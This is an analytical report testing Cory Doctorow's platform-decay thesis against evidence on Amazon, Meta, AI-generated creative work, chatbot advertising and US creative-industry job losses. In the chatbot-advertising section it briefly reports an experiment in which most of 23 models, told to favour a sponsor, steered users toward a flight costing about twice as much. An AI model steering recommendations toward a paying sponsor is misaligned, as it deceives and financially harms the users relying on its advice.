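The complaint, which the trade site PPC Land describes, concerns the kind of auction in the cable example. Amazon told advertisers that the winner might pay less than its bid. The FTC alleges that for seven years Amazon secretly overrode the results and charged winners their full bid close to 80% of the time. A's seller, who should have paid $2, would have paid $3 and made nothing on the sale. The FTC says Amazon took tens of billions of dollars this way from more than a million brands and sellers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that consumers had ultimately borne most of the cost.

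Amazon answers that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices and that advertisers lost nothing. Adjusted for inflation, the average price of a click on its main type of search advert was flat from 2019 to 2024. The share of clicks that led to a sale rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025. If click prices stayed flat in those years, the advertising cost of each sale fell by about 19%.

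Amazon also says that the average winning bid fell by 50% from 2019 to 2025. Since click prices stayed flat, this suggests that winners now pay much closer to what they bid. Amazon could have begun charging them their full bids, or advertisers could have noticed what clicks cost them and bid less, which is roughly how Amazon says they behave. Both sides could be partly right, because Amazon may have misdescribed its auction while many advertisers protected themselves by bidding less, without knowing how it worked.

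However, a flat price per click doesn't rule out attention rents, because a seller that once got most of its clicks free and now pays for half of them has higher costs.

In November the FTC revealed a further allegation that Amazon secretly raised advertising prices by as much as 250% to bring in an extra $87 million worldwide, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. That sum is just over 0.1% of Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue, so its ad prices in general can't have risen by 250%.

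### Who could leave Amazon?

Amazon's marketplace clearly passes the first test, and its sellers are good candidates for the third. A campaign page on Action Network estimates that Amazon handles 37.6% of American online sales and that independent sellers account for about 60% of what it sells. A merchant who left would lose access to more than a third of that market.

The same estimate counts against the second test, since Americans already do more than 60% of their online shopping elsewhere. Prime members have paid for delivery in advance and waste some of that money if they buy from another shop, but they can do so without cancelling. People who have bought audiobooks from Amazon have more to lose by leaving. Habit, trust in the rankings and perhaps a lack of lower prices elsewhere do more than lock-in to keep ordinary shoppers at Amazon.

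The evidence that sellers depend on Amazon and that Amazon has gained is therefore stronger than the evidence that it trapped its shoppers. This weakens the strict form of the thesis, which relies on captive users to explain why sellers must stay. Sellers will stay as long as shoppers do, whether or not those shoppers are free to leave.

### Facebook: from friends' posts to recommended videos

In Doctorow's history of Facebook, the site first showed users what they had asked to see, mostly posts from people they knew. Facebook then offered better terms to advertisers and publishers. It charged advertisers little, gave them detailed personal data for choosing an audience, and worked to ensure that real people saw their adverts. Publishers could post a short excerpt with a link, and Facebook would show it to people who had never chosen to follow them. Once advertisers and publishers depended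 on this traffic, Facebook raised the price of reaching people and gave away less for free.

The change in what users see is well documented. In the FTC's case against Meta, the judge found that Americans spend only about 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, the figure is about 7%. Much of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which software selects by predicting what will hold each person's attention.

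A fall in the share of friends' posts doesn't establish that the service got worse. Some users may prefer the videos, and others may see fewer posts because their friends now write in private messages. To pass the fourth test, the change must have left people worse off by their own standards.

The shift to video also weakens the network effects that are supposed to keep users on Facebook. Videos from strangers are just as entertaining to someone whose friends don't use the app, and TikTok has them too, so users lose less by leaving as Facebook relies more on recommended videos.

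### What the court decided about Meta

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, arguing that the company had illegally protected a monopoly by buying two rising competitors, Instagram and WhatsApp. To win, the FTC had to define the market that Meta allegedly monopolised. It chose "personal social networking", meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family, and left out TikTok and YouTube, which it classed as video entertainment.

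Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025. As the law firm Steptoe reports, he found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had "evolved to have nearly identical" features and that people treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. With those two in the market, the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. The judge also did not accept the FTC's argument that Meta's power allowed it to show more adverts and offer a worse service.

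This is the only one of the three cases to have produced findings after a trial, and those findings count against the thesis. If people readily shift their time from Facebook to TikTok, Meta has less freedom to mistreat them than Doctorow supposes.

However, people can switch to another video service more easily than they can move a group. The parent in Doctorow's baseball example can watch TikTok and still need Facebook for the group. Competition for viewing time may stop Meta from making its videos dull, but it does little for that parent. Lock-in on Facebook probably now applies more to particular uses, such as groups and event notices, than to the service as a whole.

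The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* that the FTC's main argument is that the court should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the FTC sued in 2020, not when the case came to trial. The timing also matters for platform decay, because users may have had few alternatives when the service began to change and more later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta in August, when the appeal court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

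### Are users worse off?

In an article published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Ruby Thelot, who teaches design and media theory at New York University, argues that social media has not decayed at all. The firm has invested in social media companies, which is a good reason to check the article's evidence, but not to dismiss it.

Thelot argues that more people use the platforms than ever and say they are satisfied, according to 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real*. He blames the complaints on "platform narcissism", saying that people who enjoyed Facebook when they were young mistake a change in their own lives for a decline in the service. He advises a 55-year-old who watches short videos to "take care of your kids".

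For satisfaction, he relies on the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a private survey company. In its 2026 entertainment study, social media scored 75 out of 100, up 1% in a year. Facebook rose 3% to 72 and YouTube scored highest at 79, according to the ACSI (2026) press release. The study's 30,886 completed surveys covered five industries (ACSI, 2026), including television, music streaming and online betting, so the social media score is based on only some of them.

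404 Media, a technology news site, replies that the survey mainly measures technical performance. It lists questions about loading speed, crashes, navigation and the reliability of video clips, and agrees that the apps perform well in these areas. It then cites polls in which people judge social media more broadly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 52% said they spent too much time on social media and 35% said it caused them stress. In a Pew poll, six in ten Americans supported a ban for children under 16.

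The reply is only partly right about the survey. ACSI also asks how relevant the content is, and it reported better scores for privacy, the trustworthiness of adverts and what people feel they get for their time. These bear directly on Doctorow's complaints. However, a poll about banning children from social media doesn't show whether the service has got worse for the adults who use it.

Neither side's figures settle whether users are locked in. Satisfaction scores come from people who still use a service, so they can rise when unhappy users leave. Suppose 50 users rate a platform at 90 and another 50 rate it at 50, for an average of 70. If 20 of the unhappy users quit, the average rises to 75, even though nobody has changed their rating. A change in the mix of users may also help explain why the score for Bluesky, a small rival, fell from 82 to 73 in its second year in the survey, since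 its first users were probably enthusiasts.

Facebook's high satisfaction score of 72 counts against one version of the thesis, in which a platform keeps vast numbers of people who dislike it. If most users stayed only because of lock-in, the score should be much lower. But a one-year rise in the score doesn't show whether the service is better or worse than it was ten years ago, and people can be content with a service they would find hard to leave.

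Usage is even less informative, because people who enjoy a platform, people who need it and people who can't stop scrolling all add to the total. An Edison Research survey, reported by Urban Insite, found that 85% of Americans aged 12 and over use social media and that 57% of adults would ban it for under-16s. Many people evidently use social media while disapproving of at least some of its effects.

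Regret is more relevant, but it has more than one cause. Someone who keeps opening an app they could delete without losing anything has a problem with self-control, not lock-in. 404 Media's better examples of lock-in are jobseekers who need LinkedIn and parents whose school community organises on Facebook or WhatsApp. They would lose something specific by leaving, though the article doesn't estimate how many there are.

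A better survey would ask users how much money they would want to leave Facebook on their own, and how much if all their friends moved to another service with them. If the first sum were large and the second small, their contacts would be keeping them on Facebook. To test Thelot's point about age, researchers could compare today's 30-year-olds with people who were 30 a decade ago.

### How well the stages hold up

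The move from the first stage to the second is the easiest to document. Amazon describes a time when it ranked products by reviews and sales, before it let sellers pay for placement. Facebook's users now spend most of their time there on things their friends did not post. There is less evidence of how generously the platforms treated business customers in between, and for Facebook's publishers it is largely Doctorow's own account.

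The evidence for the third stage is stronger for Amazon than for Facebook, and stronger for sellers than for shoppers. Amazon's advertising income is documented, but the claim that the company knowingly made search worse to earn it is still an allegation. The FTC lost its case against Meta at trial, though the appeal could change that result.

The prediction that platforms then die is the weakest part of the thesis. Krugman and Belleflamme gave theoretical reasons to doubt it, and neither Facebook nor Amazon has collapsed. The best sign in Doctorow's favour is that Meta recently reported its first fall in users, according to 404 Media. It lost 20 million, less than 1% of the more than three billion people who use its apps. Doctorow gave no date by which a decaying platform should collapse, so supporters can always say that the end is still to come.

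## How the thesis was extended to AI and creative work

Critics have extended Doctorow's thesis from platforms such as Amazon and Facebook to AI itself, often running three separate claims together.

One claim is that publishers and studios replace creative workers with AI and sell the public a worse product. A company that only sells its own work fails the first of the five tests.

In another case, a platform such as YouTube might use AI against both sides of its market by filling feeds with cheap generated videos that viewers never asked for and that take the audience away from people who make their own. This could pass all five tests.

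One forecast is that AI services such as ChatGPT, which serve users well now, will get worse or more expensive once people and companies depend on them.

### Doctorow's argument about AI and jobs

Doctorow has written most about employers. His December 2025 lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, which he posted on his blog Pluralistic, summarises the argument of his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which came out in June 2026.

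Doctorow's argument starts with the stock market, where investors pay more for each dollar of a company's profit if they expect that profit to grow. His figures are $10 for Target, a mature retailer, and $36 for Amazon. At those rates, a company that earns $1 billion a year is worth $36 billion while investors expect growth and $10 billion once they don't. The lower share price also makes it harder for the company to hire people and buy other companies with its shares. Google has about 90% of the search market and little room to grow there, so its executives need something new to promise investors. Doctorow thinks AI now meets that need, as cryptocurrency and the metaverse once did.

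He argues that AI companies promise investors a share of other companies' wage bills. An employer would dismiss a worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half for the AI. In Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, a 2026 interview about the book, he imagined a hospital whose ten radiologists cost $3 million a year. The hospital dismisses nine of them, and its shareholders split the $2.7 million saved with the AI company. He doesn't expect this to happen to radiologists soon, because they are scarce and can dictate how they use the tools.

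The tenth radiologist, who approves the machine's reports all day, is what Doctorow calls a reverse centaur. A centaur is a person with a machine to help them, such as a writer with a spell-checker. A reverse centaur serves the machine and has to keep up with it. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, so the radiologist will miss some and take the blame. Doctorow calls this role an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies. An editor who had to approve a hundred generated articles a day would be in much the same position.

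Doctorow's most contestable claim is that employers will buy an AI system that does the job worse than a worker. He says AI can't do your job, but a salesman can persuade your boss that it can. That may explain why an employer buys the system, but not why it would keep using it after customers complained. It would do so only if customers were locked in or couldn't see the difference, or if the savings exceeded the lost sales. The stock-market argument doesn't explain this either, because it concerns the companies that sell AI. The argument also fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI, which had no mature business to protect.

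Doctorow says illustrators earn so little that if AI put all of them out of work, the savings would be undetectable beside the cost of building and running image generators. He therefore regards AI art as advertising that amazes the public and suggests to employers that AI could replace better-paid staff too. He thinks artists unintentionally help to sell AI when they warn that it will take their jobs.

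He offers no figures for illustrators' total pay, but his concession separates the motives of AI companies from those of publishers. OpenAI may have no interest in a $300 illustration fee, but a small magazine that pays it every week clearly does. The wish to save money is enough to explain why the magazine stops hiring illustrators.

### Can audiences tell, and do they mind?

Doctorow defines art as the transfer of a feeling from an artist's mind to someone else's. An image generator spreads a few sentences of instructions over a million pixels, so hardly any of the picture expresses anything. He accepts that people can express more by writing detailed prompts, choosing among many versions or retouching the result. Blind tests can show whether audiences notice anything missing, though they can't refute a definition of art.

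Whether writers prefer human or AI short prose depends on how the AI was trained. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to compete with three language models at writing passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of admired authors. The same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were human. When the models worked only from prompts, the judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained models on authors' complete works, the judges preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

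Passages of a few hundred words don't test whether a writer can sustain a book. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. Fifteen keen readers compared published human translations of recent novels with AI translations, reading about 8,000 words of each version. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772, a clear preference. Yet they correctly identified the AI translation only 17 times out of 30.

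Those readers often noticed that one version was better without knowing which one a machine had produced. They were still keen to read on after 54% of the AI excerpts, compared with 66% of the human ones. A publisher might accept that drop in interest, since the AI subscriptions for the entire experiment cost $400.

Conversely, a difference can be easy to detect without being a fault. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human short stories with stories that five AI models wrote from matching prompts. Using only choices about plot, time and character, and not style, its software scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it separated the human stories from the AI ones. The human stories jumped around more in time and left more moral doubt. The AI stories explained their themes more and had tidier plots, though some readers prefer tidy plots.

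The AI stories were also more similar to one another. A reader could enjoy any one of them and still find a shop full of them dull, and blind comparisons of single works won't detect that loss.

The main evidence on images dates from late 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were human or AI-made. The median score was 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. However, the AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so the test is compatible with Doctorow's point about human selection.

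Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which people liked the same work less after learning that AI had made it. If listeners or readers care who made a work, a company that switches to AI without telling them takes away something they value, even if they can't hear or see the change.

There is much less evidence on music. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a test in which 53 listeners compared an AI piece with one by Beethoven. Thirty listeners thought the AI piece was the human one and 21 chose Beethoven's, a difference that chance could explain. The test is weak evidence about the pop songs that commercial generators produce. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) warns that such tests "risk conflating imitation with quality", since a piece can sound just like Beethoven and still be boring.

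Audiences may get better at noticing AI-generated writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which most people did little better than chance at identifying AI text, but people who used AI for writing every day identified AI non-fiction accurately.

The claim that "AI can't do the job" is therefore too strong for short prose and selected pictures. For literary translation, the evidence supports the weaker claim that AI does the job acceptably but people do it somewhat better. That test used models from early 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

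### If the work is just as good

Doctorow says mass unemployment would still be a problem if AI could do people's jobs, but he would then lose his main reason for expecting the public to side with workers. He urges critics to stress that AI products will be substandard, so that customers see they share an interest with the people who used to do the work. A magazine reader who gets equally good pictures from AI doesn't share that interest, and may gain if the magazine becomes cheaper.

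Illustrators would still lose, as in the earlier example where AI cut the fee from nearly $300 to $120. If magazines compete hard for readers, some of the savings will reach readers as lower prices. Otherwise, the magazines' owners will keep them. Either way, readers get the same quality as before, so only the illustrators' terms could pass the fourth test.

### Copyright or collective bargaining

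Many artists want copyright law to require AI companies to get permission before training on their work. Doctorow thinks this would mostly help the artists' employers. By his count, five publishers, four studios, three record labels, two app stores and one seller of ebooks and audiobooks dominate the market for creative work. He thinks these companies would add a clause to their standard contracts that transferred the new right to themselves. He compares granting the right to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will take. He says copyright has expanded since 1976, while creative workers' share of the media industry's income has fallen to its lowest level ever.

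Doctorow prefers two other measures. The first is the US Copyright Office's refusal to register works made entirely by AI. Anyone may copy such works, so a studio that wants to own its film must pay people to make it. The second is sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers at once. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 took this away from most American workers, but Hollywood's guilds kept it. Screenwriters used it in their 2023 strike, and Doctorow told Democracy Now! that they are the only people who have really beaten back AI at work.

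The case for a training right is based on competition. Chakrabarty and Dhillon summarise the legal scholar Jane Ginsburg's argument that AI companies copy books and then compete with them in the same markets. Their own experiment suggests that the copies are valuable, since expert judges preferred the AI's prose only after the models had trained on complete works.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this competition among 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. In one of every five books, detection software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written. Those books sold less than average, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. In seven of eight genres, books released in 2025 with no detected AI text earned less in their first three months than such books released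 in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI had arrived last and was least used, and where revenue per book rose by 35%.

The pattern is consistent with AI books diluting the market, though stronger competition among human authors could also have lowered their earnings. Dilution matters in court because American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and this depends partly on how much the copying harms the market for the original. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria singled out dilution as an argument that could decide whether copying is fair use, but said he lacked evidence of it. The law is therefore less settled than Doctorow's lecture suggests.

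Doctorow's lunch-money objection is strongest for a screenwriter who has to accept a studio's contract. Self-published novelists own their rights, although Amazon could demand a licence as a condition of sale. A law could also forbid creators from signing the right away. In the lecture, Doctorow himself describes a right that helped creators, which lets American musicians reclaim old recordings from their labels. He says it made the difference for some older musicians between paying the rent and ending up on the street.

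Doctorow's remedies have gaps too. Losing copyright would hurt a studio that wants to own a character for decades, but a newspaper loses little if someone copies an AI-generated picture it ran yesterday. People also have to know that AI made a work before they can safely copy it, and none of the books in the Amazon sample disclosed whether they contained AI text. Sectoral bargaining does nothing for a self-published novelist, who has no employer to bargain with. The writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed wanted both stronger copyright and stronger unions, and Doctorow's argument for unions does not rule out having both.

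### Slop, and whom users blame

"Slop" is a common name for cheap, mass-produced AI content. Li and Banks (2026) argue in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that social media platforms pay for it and help people make it. TikTok rewards creators for videos that spread widely, and Google has built its video generator into YouTube Shorts. This would be platform decay through AI if viewers get worse feeds, human video-makers lose their audience, and the platform earns more. But platforms have responded differently to slop. Pinterest has added filters for AI images, while a Facebook executive said the company treats slop like any other content.

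Li and Banks also analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments, written between January 2023 and October 2025, that used the phrase "AI slop". The most common complaints were about the content, including deformed bodies, senseless plots and cruelty to animals. When users assigned blame, they tended to blame people and companies more than the AI systems. They accused creators of laziness, and advertisers and technology executives of putting profit before quality.

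Platform decay, in the loose sense of a site getting worse, came up 41 times. Some users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or deleted ten years of viewing history but still saw slop. Others talked about cancelling subscriptions or moving elsewhere, which suggests they didn't feel locked in.

Enjoyment came up 68 times, even though the search phrase is an insult. This shows that some people knowingly watch slop for fun, so a feed with more of it isn't worse for everyone. The counts don't measure public opinion, because some of the forums exist largely to collect bad AI content.

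### Will chatbots decay too?

Tim O'Reilly, who helped develop the idea of attention rents, thinks new AI companies are still in the stage of pleasing their users. He quotes an analysis by Google's Gemini that puts them further along, starting to court businesses, but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence, and he is "a bit more hopeful". He worries because investors are paying for most of the expansion, and a company whose users don't cover its costs will be tempted to exploit someone to make up the difference.

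Advertising is one way to cover these costs. ChatGPT began showing adverts in early 2026 on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. In August, OpenAI reported that the adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year, less than a dollar for each weekly user (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 21 October they had reached 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). That month the company introduced picture adverts, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows them on screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

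Microsoft's Copilot shows adverts, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to target adverts on Facebook and Instagram. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that the Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity had no adverts in early December 2026, though Google was hiring someone to bring them to Gemini.

OpenAI says it labels adverts, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT tells users, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Breaking that promise would be technically easy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gently instructed 23 models to favour a sponsor, and most recommended a flight that cost about twice as much. The experiment is not evidence that OpenAI does this.

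Adverts can also help some users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly chatbot company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. The company can't observe how much each user values quality, which the model represents as a number θ between 0 and 1. Without adverts, each unit of quality for a user at θ is worth θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) to the company before costs, where F(θ) is the share of users below θ and f(θ) is how densely users cluster around θ. The company subtracts the second term because, when it improves a cheaper plan, it must charge users with higher θ less to stop them switching to that plan.

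If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. The company gives them nothing useful, even though they would value a useful service. Advertising income can make some of them worth serving. This is close to OpenAI's argument that adverts help keep ChatGPT free.

However, people who pay to avoid adverts can lose. Suppose a keen user values the ad-free plan at $20 and a middle plan at $12, and the middle plan costs $5. The middle plan would leave this user $7 better off, so the company can charge at most $13 for the ad-free plan. The company then adds adverts to the middle plan, which lowers its value to this user to $10, and cuts its price to $4. The user would now gain only $6 from the middle plan, so the company can charge up to $14 for the ad-free plan, although the ad-free plan has not improved.

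Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on adverts can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit. However, the company in their model has no rivals, while real users can move to a chatbot without adverts. The model also has no lock-in and no period of early generosity, so it shows how a plan can be poor from the start rather than how it decays.

Employers may find it harder to leave an AI service than individual users do. Doctorow expects most AI companies to fail, and warns that businesses won't be able to find and rehire most of the people they dismissed. That difficulty could also let the surviving AI companies raise their prices. Suppose a publisher closes an art department that cost $300,000 a year and pays $50,000 for a generator that does equally good work. If rebuilding the department would cost an extra $100,000, the generator's owner could charge almost $400,000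 for the next year before the publisher would gain by going back. Only rival generators would keep the price down, and the publisher could switch to one far more easily than it could rehire its artists.

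## Job losses in American media and how far AI explains them

American media companies have lost many jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. The only comparable losses in modern times came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and America is not in a recession now.

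For Politano, perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts lost jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing. Software that can generate a song or a video cannot replace a night at a concert. Politano also warns that it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. The technology news site Futurism left that caution out of the headline when it reported the findings in Wilkins's *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (2026).

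### Checking the count

*Picture this* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts film and video production at 289,100 jobs in October 2022 and 185,200 in February 2026. That is a loss of 103,900, so the figure of "more than 100,000" is accurate. The loss is 36% of production jobs, but only about 26% of jobs in production and cinemas combined, because cinemas kept nearly all their staff.

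Politano's count for publishing is harder to match. *Employment for Information*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows that newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers had 269,700 jobs in 2022 and 229,500 in 2025, a loss of about 40,000. Politano's count runs into 2026 and may cover more kinds of publisher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader total for publishing can't explain the difference, because it also includes software companies.

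The monthly figures miss many freelancers. They come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The fall in film employment is smaller when the self-employed are counted. In FRED's *Employment for Information* figures, which include them, employment in film and sound recording fell 15%, from 532,600 in 2022 to 453,300 in 2025.

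The Bureau can also revise recent figures substantially. In December 2025, FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* showed 390,000 jobs for that October. The Bureau now puts the figure at 348,000. That reduction of 42,000 is nearly as large as Politano's estimate of a year's losses across all creative industries.

Unemployment rates for such a small industry are even less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* shows unemployment among film and sound workers jumping from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, even though employers in the industry added 3,200 jobs that month. The unemployment figure comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, which probably reaches only a few hundred film and sound workers.

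### The contrast with live entertainment

FRED's *Employment for Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation* shows that jobs in performing arts and spectator sports, including self-employment, rose 7% to 1,057,400 between 2022 and 2025. But jobs in film and sound recording fell 15% over the same years, as did jobs in print publishing.

The contrast is much weaker over the latest year. These Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cover only employees, and the October 2026 numbers are preliminary.

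| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | –5.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | –4.4% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 605,000 | 592,900 | –2.0% |
| Museums and historical sites | 181,000 | 184,400 | +1.9% |
| Specialised design | 147,300 | 151,300 | +2.7% |

Live entertainment shrank too, though more slowly. Design grew, which doesn't fit a simple AI explanation well, since making images is one of the things AI does best. But the category includes interior and industrial designers, and their hiring could hide losses among graphic designers.

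Performing arts and spectator sports are also a poor comparison group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*, the category employs more ushers, lobby attendants and ticket takers (32,640) than musicians and singers (21,540). It also includes independent artists and writers, who are among the people AI might replace. Wilkins reports that work for independent artists fell while museums and performing arts companies grew.

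Even a cleaner comparison between recorded entertainment and live events would not isolate the effect of AI, because other changes also hurt recorded entertainment but spare live events. Producers can move filming of a television series from Los Angeles to Budapest, but a concert for a Chicago audience has to take place near Chicago. TikTok also competes more directly with watching television than with attending a football match.

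Something similar happened to music 25 years ago. In Politano's account, file sharing on Napster destroyed record labels' ability to charge $15 for an album, and streaming services then sold access to nearly everything for about the same price per month. Revenue from recordings never returned to its 1990s peak, and musicians came to depend on touring. Politano uses this history to show what AI might do next. It also shows that, even without generative AI, recorded work can lose value while live work gains it.

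### Older causes

Print publishing was in decline long before ChatGPT. It had 842,300 jobs in 1990 and had lost two-thirds of them by 2022. Newspapers lost about 100,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, and *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* describes faster losses after that. The FRED series implies that losses in print publishing slowed from an average of 5.9% a year between 2012 and 2022 to 5.2% a year between 2022 and 2025. If AI had added much to the decline, losses should have sped up again after 2022. AI may have replaced older causes that were running out, but the totals can be explained without it.

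Mergers eliminate jobs because two studios with 40 people each in marketing may need only 50 once combined. Mergers also leave writers and producers with one fewer buyer, which can lower pay for those who still have work.

Moving production abroad cuts American jobs, but not necessarily the total number of people who make films. Film employment in Canada, Britain or Hungary would help show whether this had happened. If it rose while American employment fell, work was probably moving abroad. If employment fell everywhere, studios were making less or using fewer people to make it.

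Social video is the hardest cause to separate from AI. Politano notes that films and television shows are losing viewing time to user-posted videos, and that more and more of those videos are made with AI. A studio that never uses AI might still lay people off because its audience is watching AI-generated clips instead. AI would then have caused those layoffs through competition, which a study of the studio's own AI use would miss.

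### Hollywood, where the causes overlap

The monthly figures for film and video production, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, help to date the losses.

| Month | Production jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 242,300 | Last months before the pandemic |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak of the streaming boom |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Eve of the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
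| February 2024 | 232,800 | Work had resumed |
| January 2025 | 196,600 | No strike for over a year |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Latest month in the series |

More than a third of the jobs lost since the peak, 37,300, went before the strikes and within five months of ChatGPT's release. AI can hardly have caused those losses, because nobody could yet generate usable film footage. The peak was also unusually high because studios had hired heavily to make shows and films for their new streaming services, and 45% of the fall that followed only returned employment to its pre-pandemic level.

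Film and sound recording together lost 36,900 jobs during the strikes, between May and August 2023, according to FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. Many of those people returned, but production lost another 36,200 jobs between February 2024 and January 2025, and 11,400 more in the following 13 months. The losses slowed even as video generators improved, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were the main cause. AI may matter more now, since film and sound recording lost 19,600 jobs in the year to October 2026.

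Productivity figures are also hard to interpret. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as output rose by 3.7% and labour input fell by 14.8%. The rise may reflect that year's strikes rather than AI, because a strike stops filming at once, while a studio can go on selling films it has already finished.

Dividing the losses among the causes is partly arbitrary. Imagine a studio that makes 16 series a year in America with 100 people on each. It cancels six because streaming no longer pays, moves four abroad, and uses AI to do the work of five people on each of the six that remain. The studio has cut 1,030 jobs, and AI seems to account for 30 of them. If it had brought in AI first, when it still had 16 series, AI would have accounted for 80. Both figures are defensible, because the studio ends up with 570 jobs in either case.

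### What the strike contracts allowed

AI was one of the issues in the 2023 strikes, and the contracts that ended them limited its use without banning it. Under the writers' contract, AI could not count as the author of a script. A studio could not make a writer use AI, and had to tell writers if any material it gave them was produced by AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the union kept its right to object.

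The actors' contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's face, body or voice. In most cases a studio needed the performer's consent to make and use one, and had to pay. Studios could also create synthetic performers who resembled no one in particular, but they had to notify the union and bargain with it before using one in a role a person would otherwise have played.

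Both contracts ran into 2026, so they were in force for most of the decline that followed the strikes, but they could not prevent it. The writers' contract set a minimum number of writers for many series, but the minimum applied only to series that studios ordered. Neither contract covered camera crews, editors or set builders. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unions of all kinds represented 12.8% of employees in film and sound recording, including cinema staff, in 2025, down from 17.8% in 2022.

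### Freelancers before and after the generators

Freelance marketplaces offer better evidence of cause, because researchers can compare different kinds of work on the same site over the same months. Most studies of these marketplaces use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs and 1,000 manual jobs a month before ChatGPT comes out. Business then slows, and manual jobs fall to 900. Without ChatGPT, writing jobs would presumably have fallen to 900 as well. If they fall to 711 instead, researchers attribute the 21% difference between 900 and 711 to ChatGPT.

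Demirci and colleagues found in 2025 that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). They also found that image generators reduced postings for image creation by 17%.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) arrived at much smaller numbers. They used employment histories from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, to compare freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. The most exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

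The two results could both be correct. Demirci and colleagues counted advertised jobs, many of which never lead to a hire, while Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers. If some freelancers give up, those who stay share the remaining work, so each loses less than the market as a whole. Hui and colleagues also measured short-term effects, so their estimates are weak evidence of how the much better AI of 2026 affects freelancers.

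Early studies disagreed about how much AI hurt image work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) examined freelancers' transactions and earnings after ChatGPT's release. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), it found little or no harm to image work, while Hui and colleagues found that designers and artists suffered about as much as writers. The choice of starting date may explain much of the difference. ChatGPT at first produced only text, so its release would not have hurt illustrators much. Hui and colleagues also examined the period after the release of image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2.

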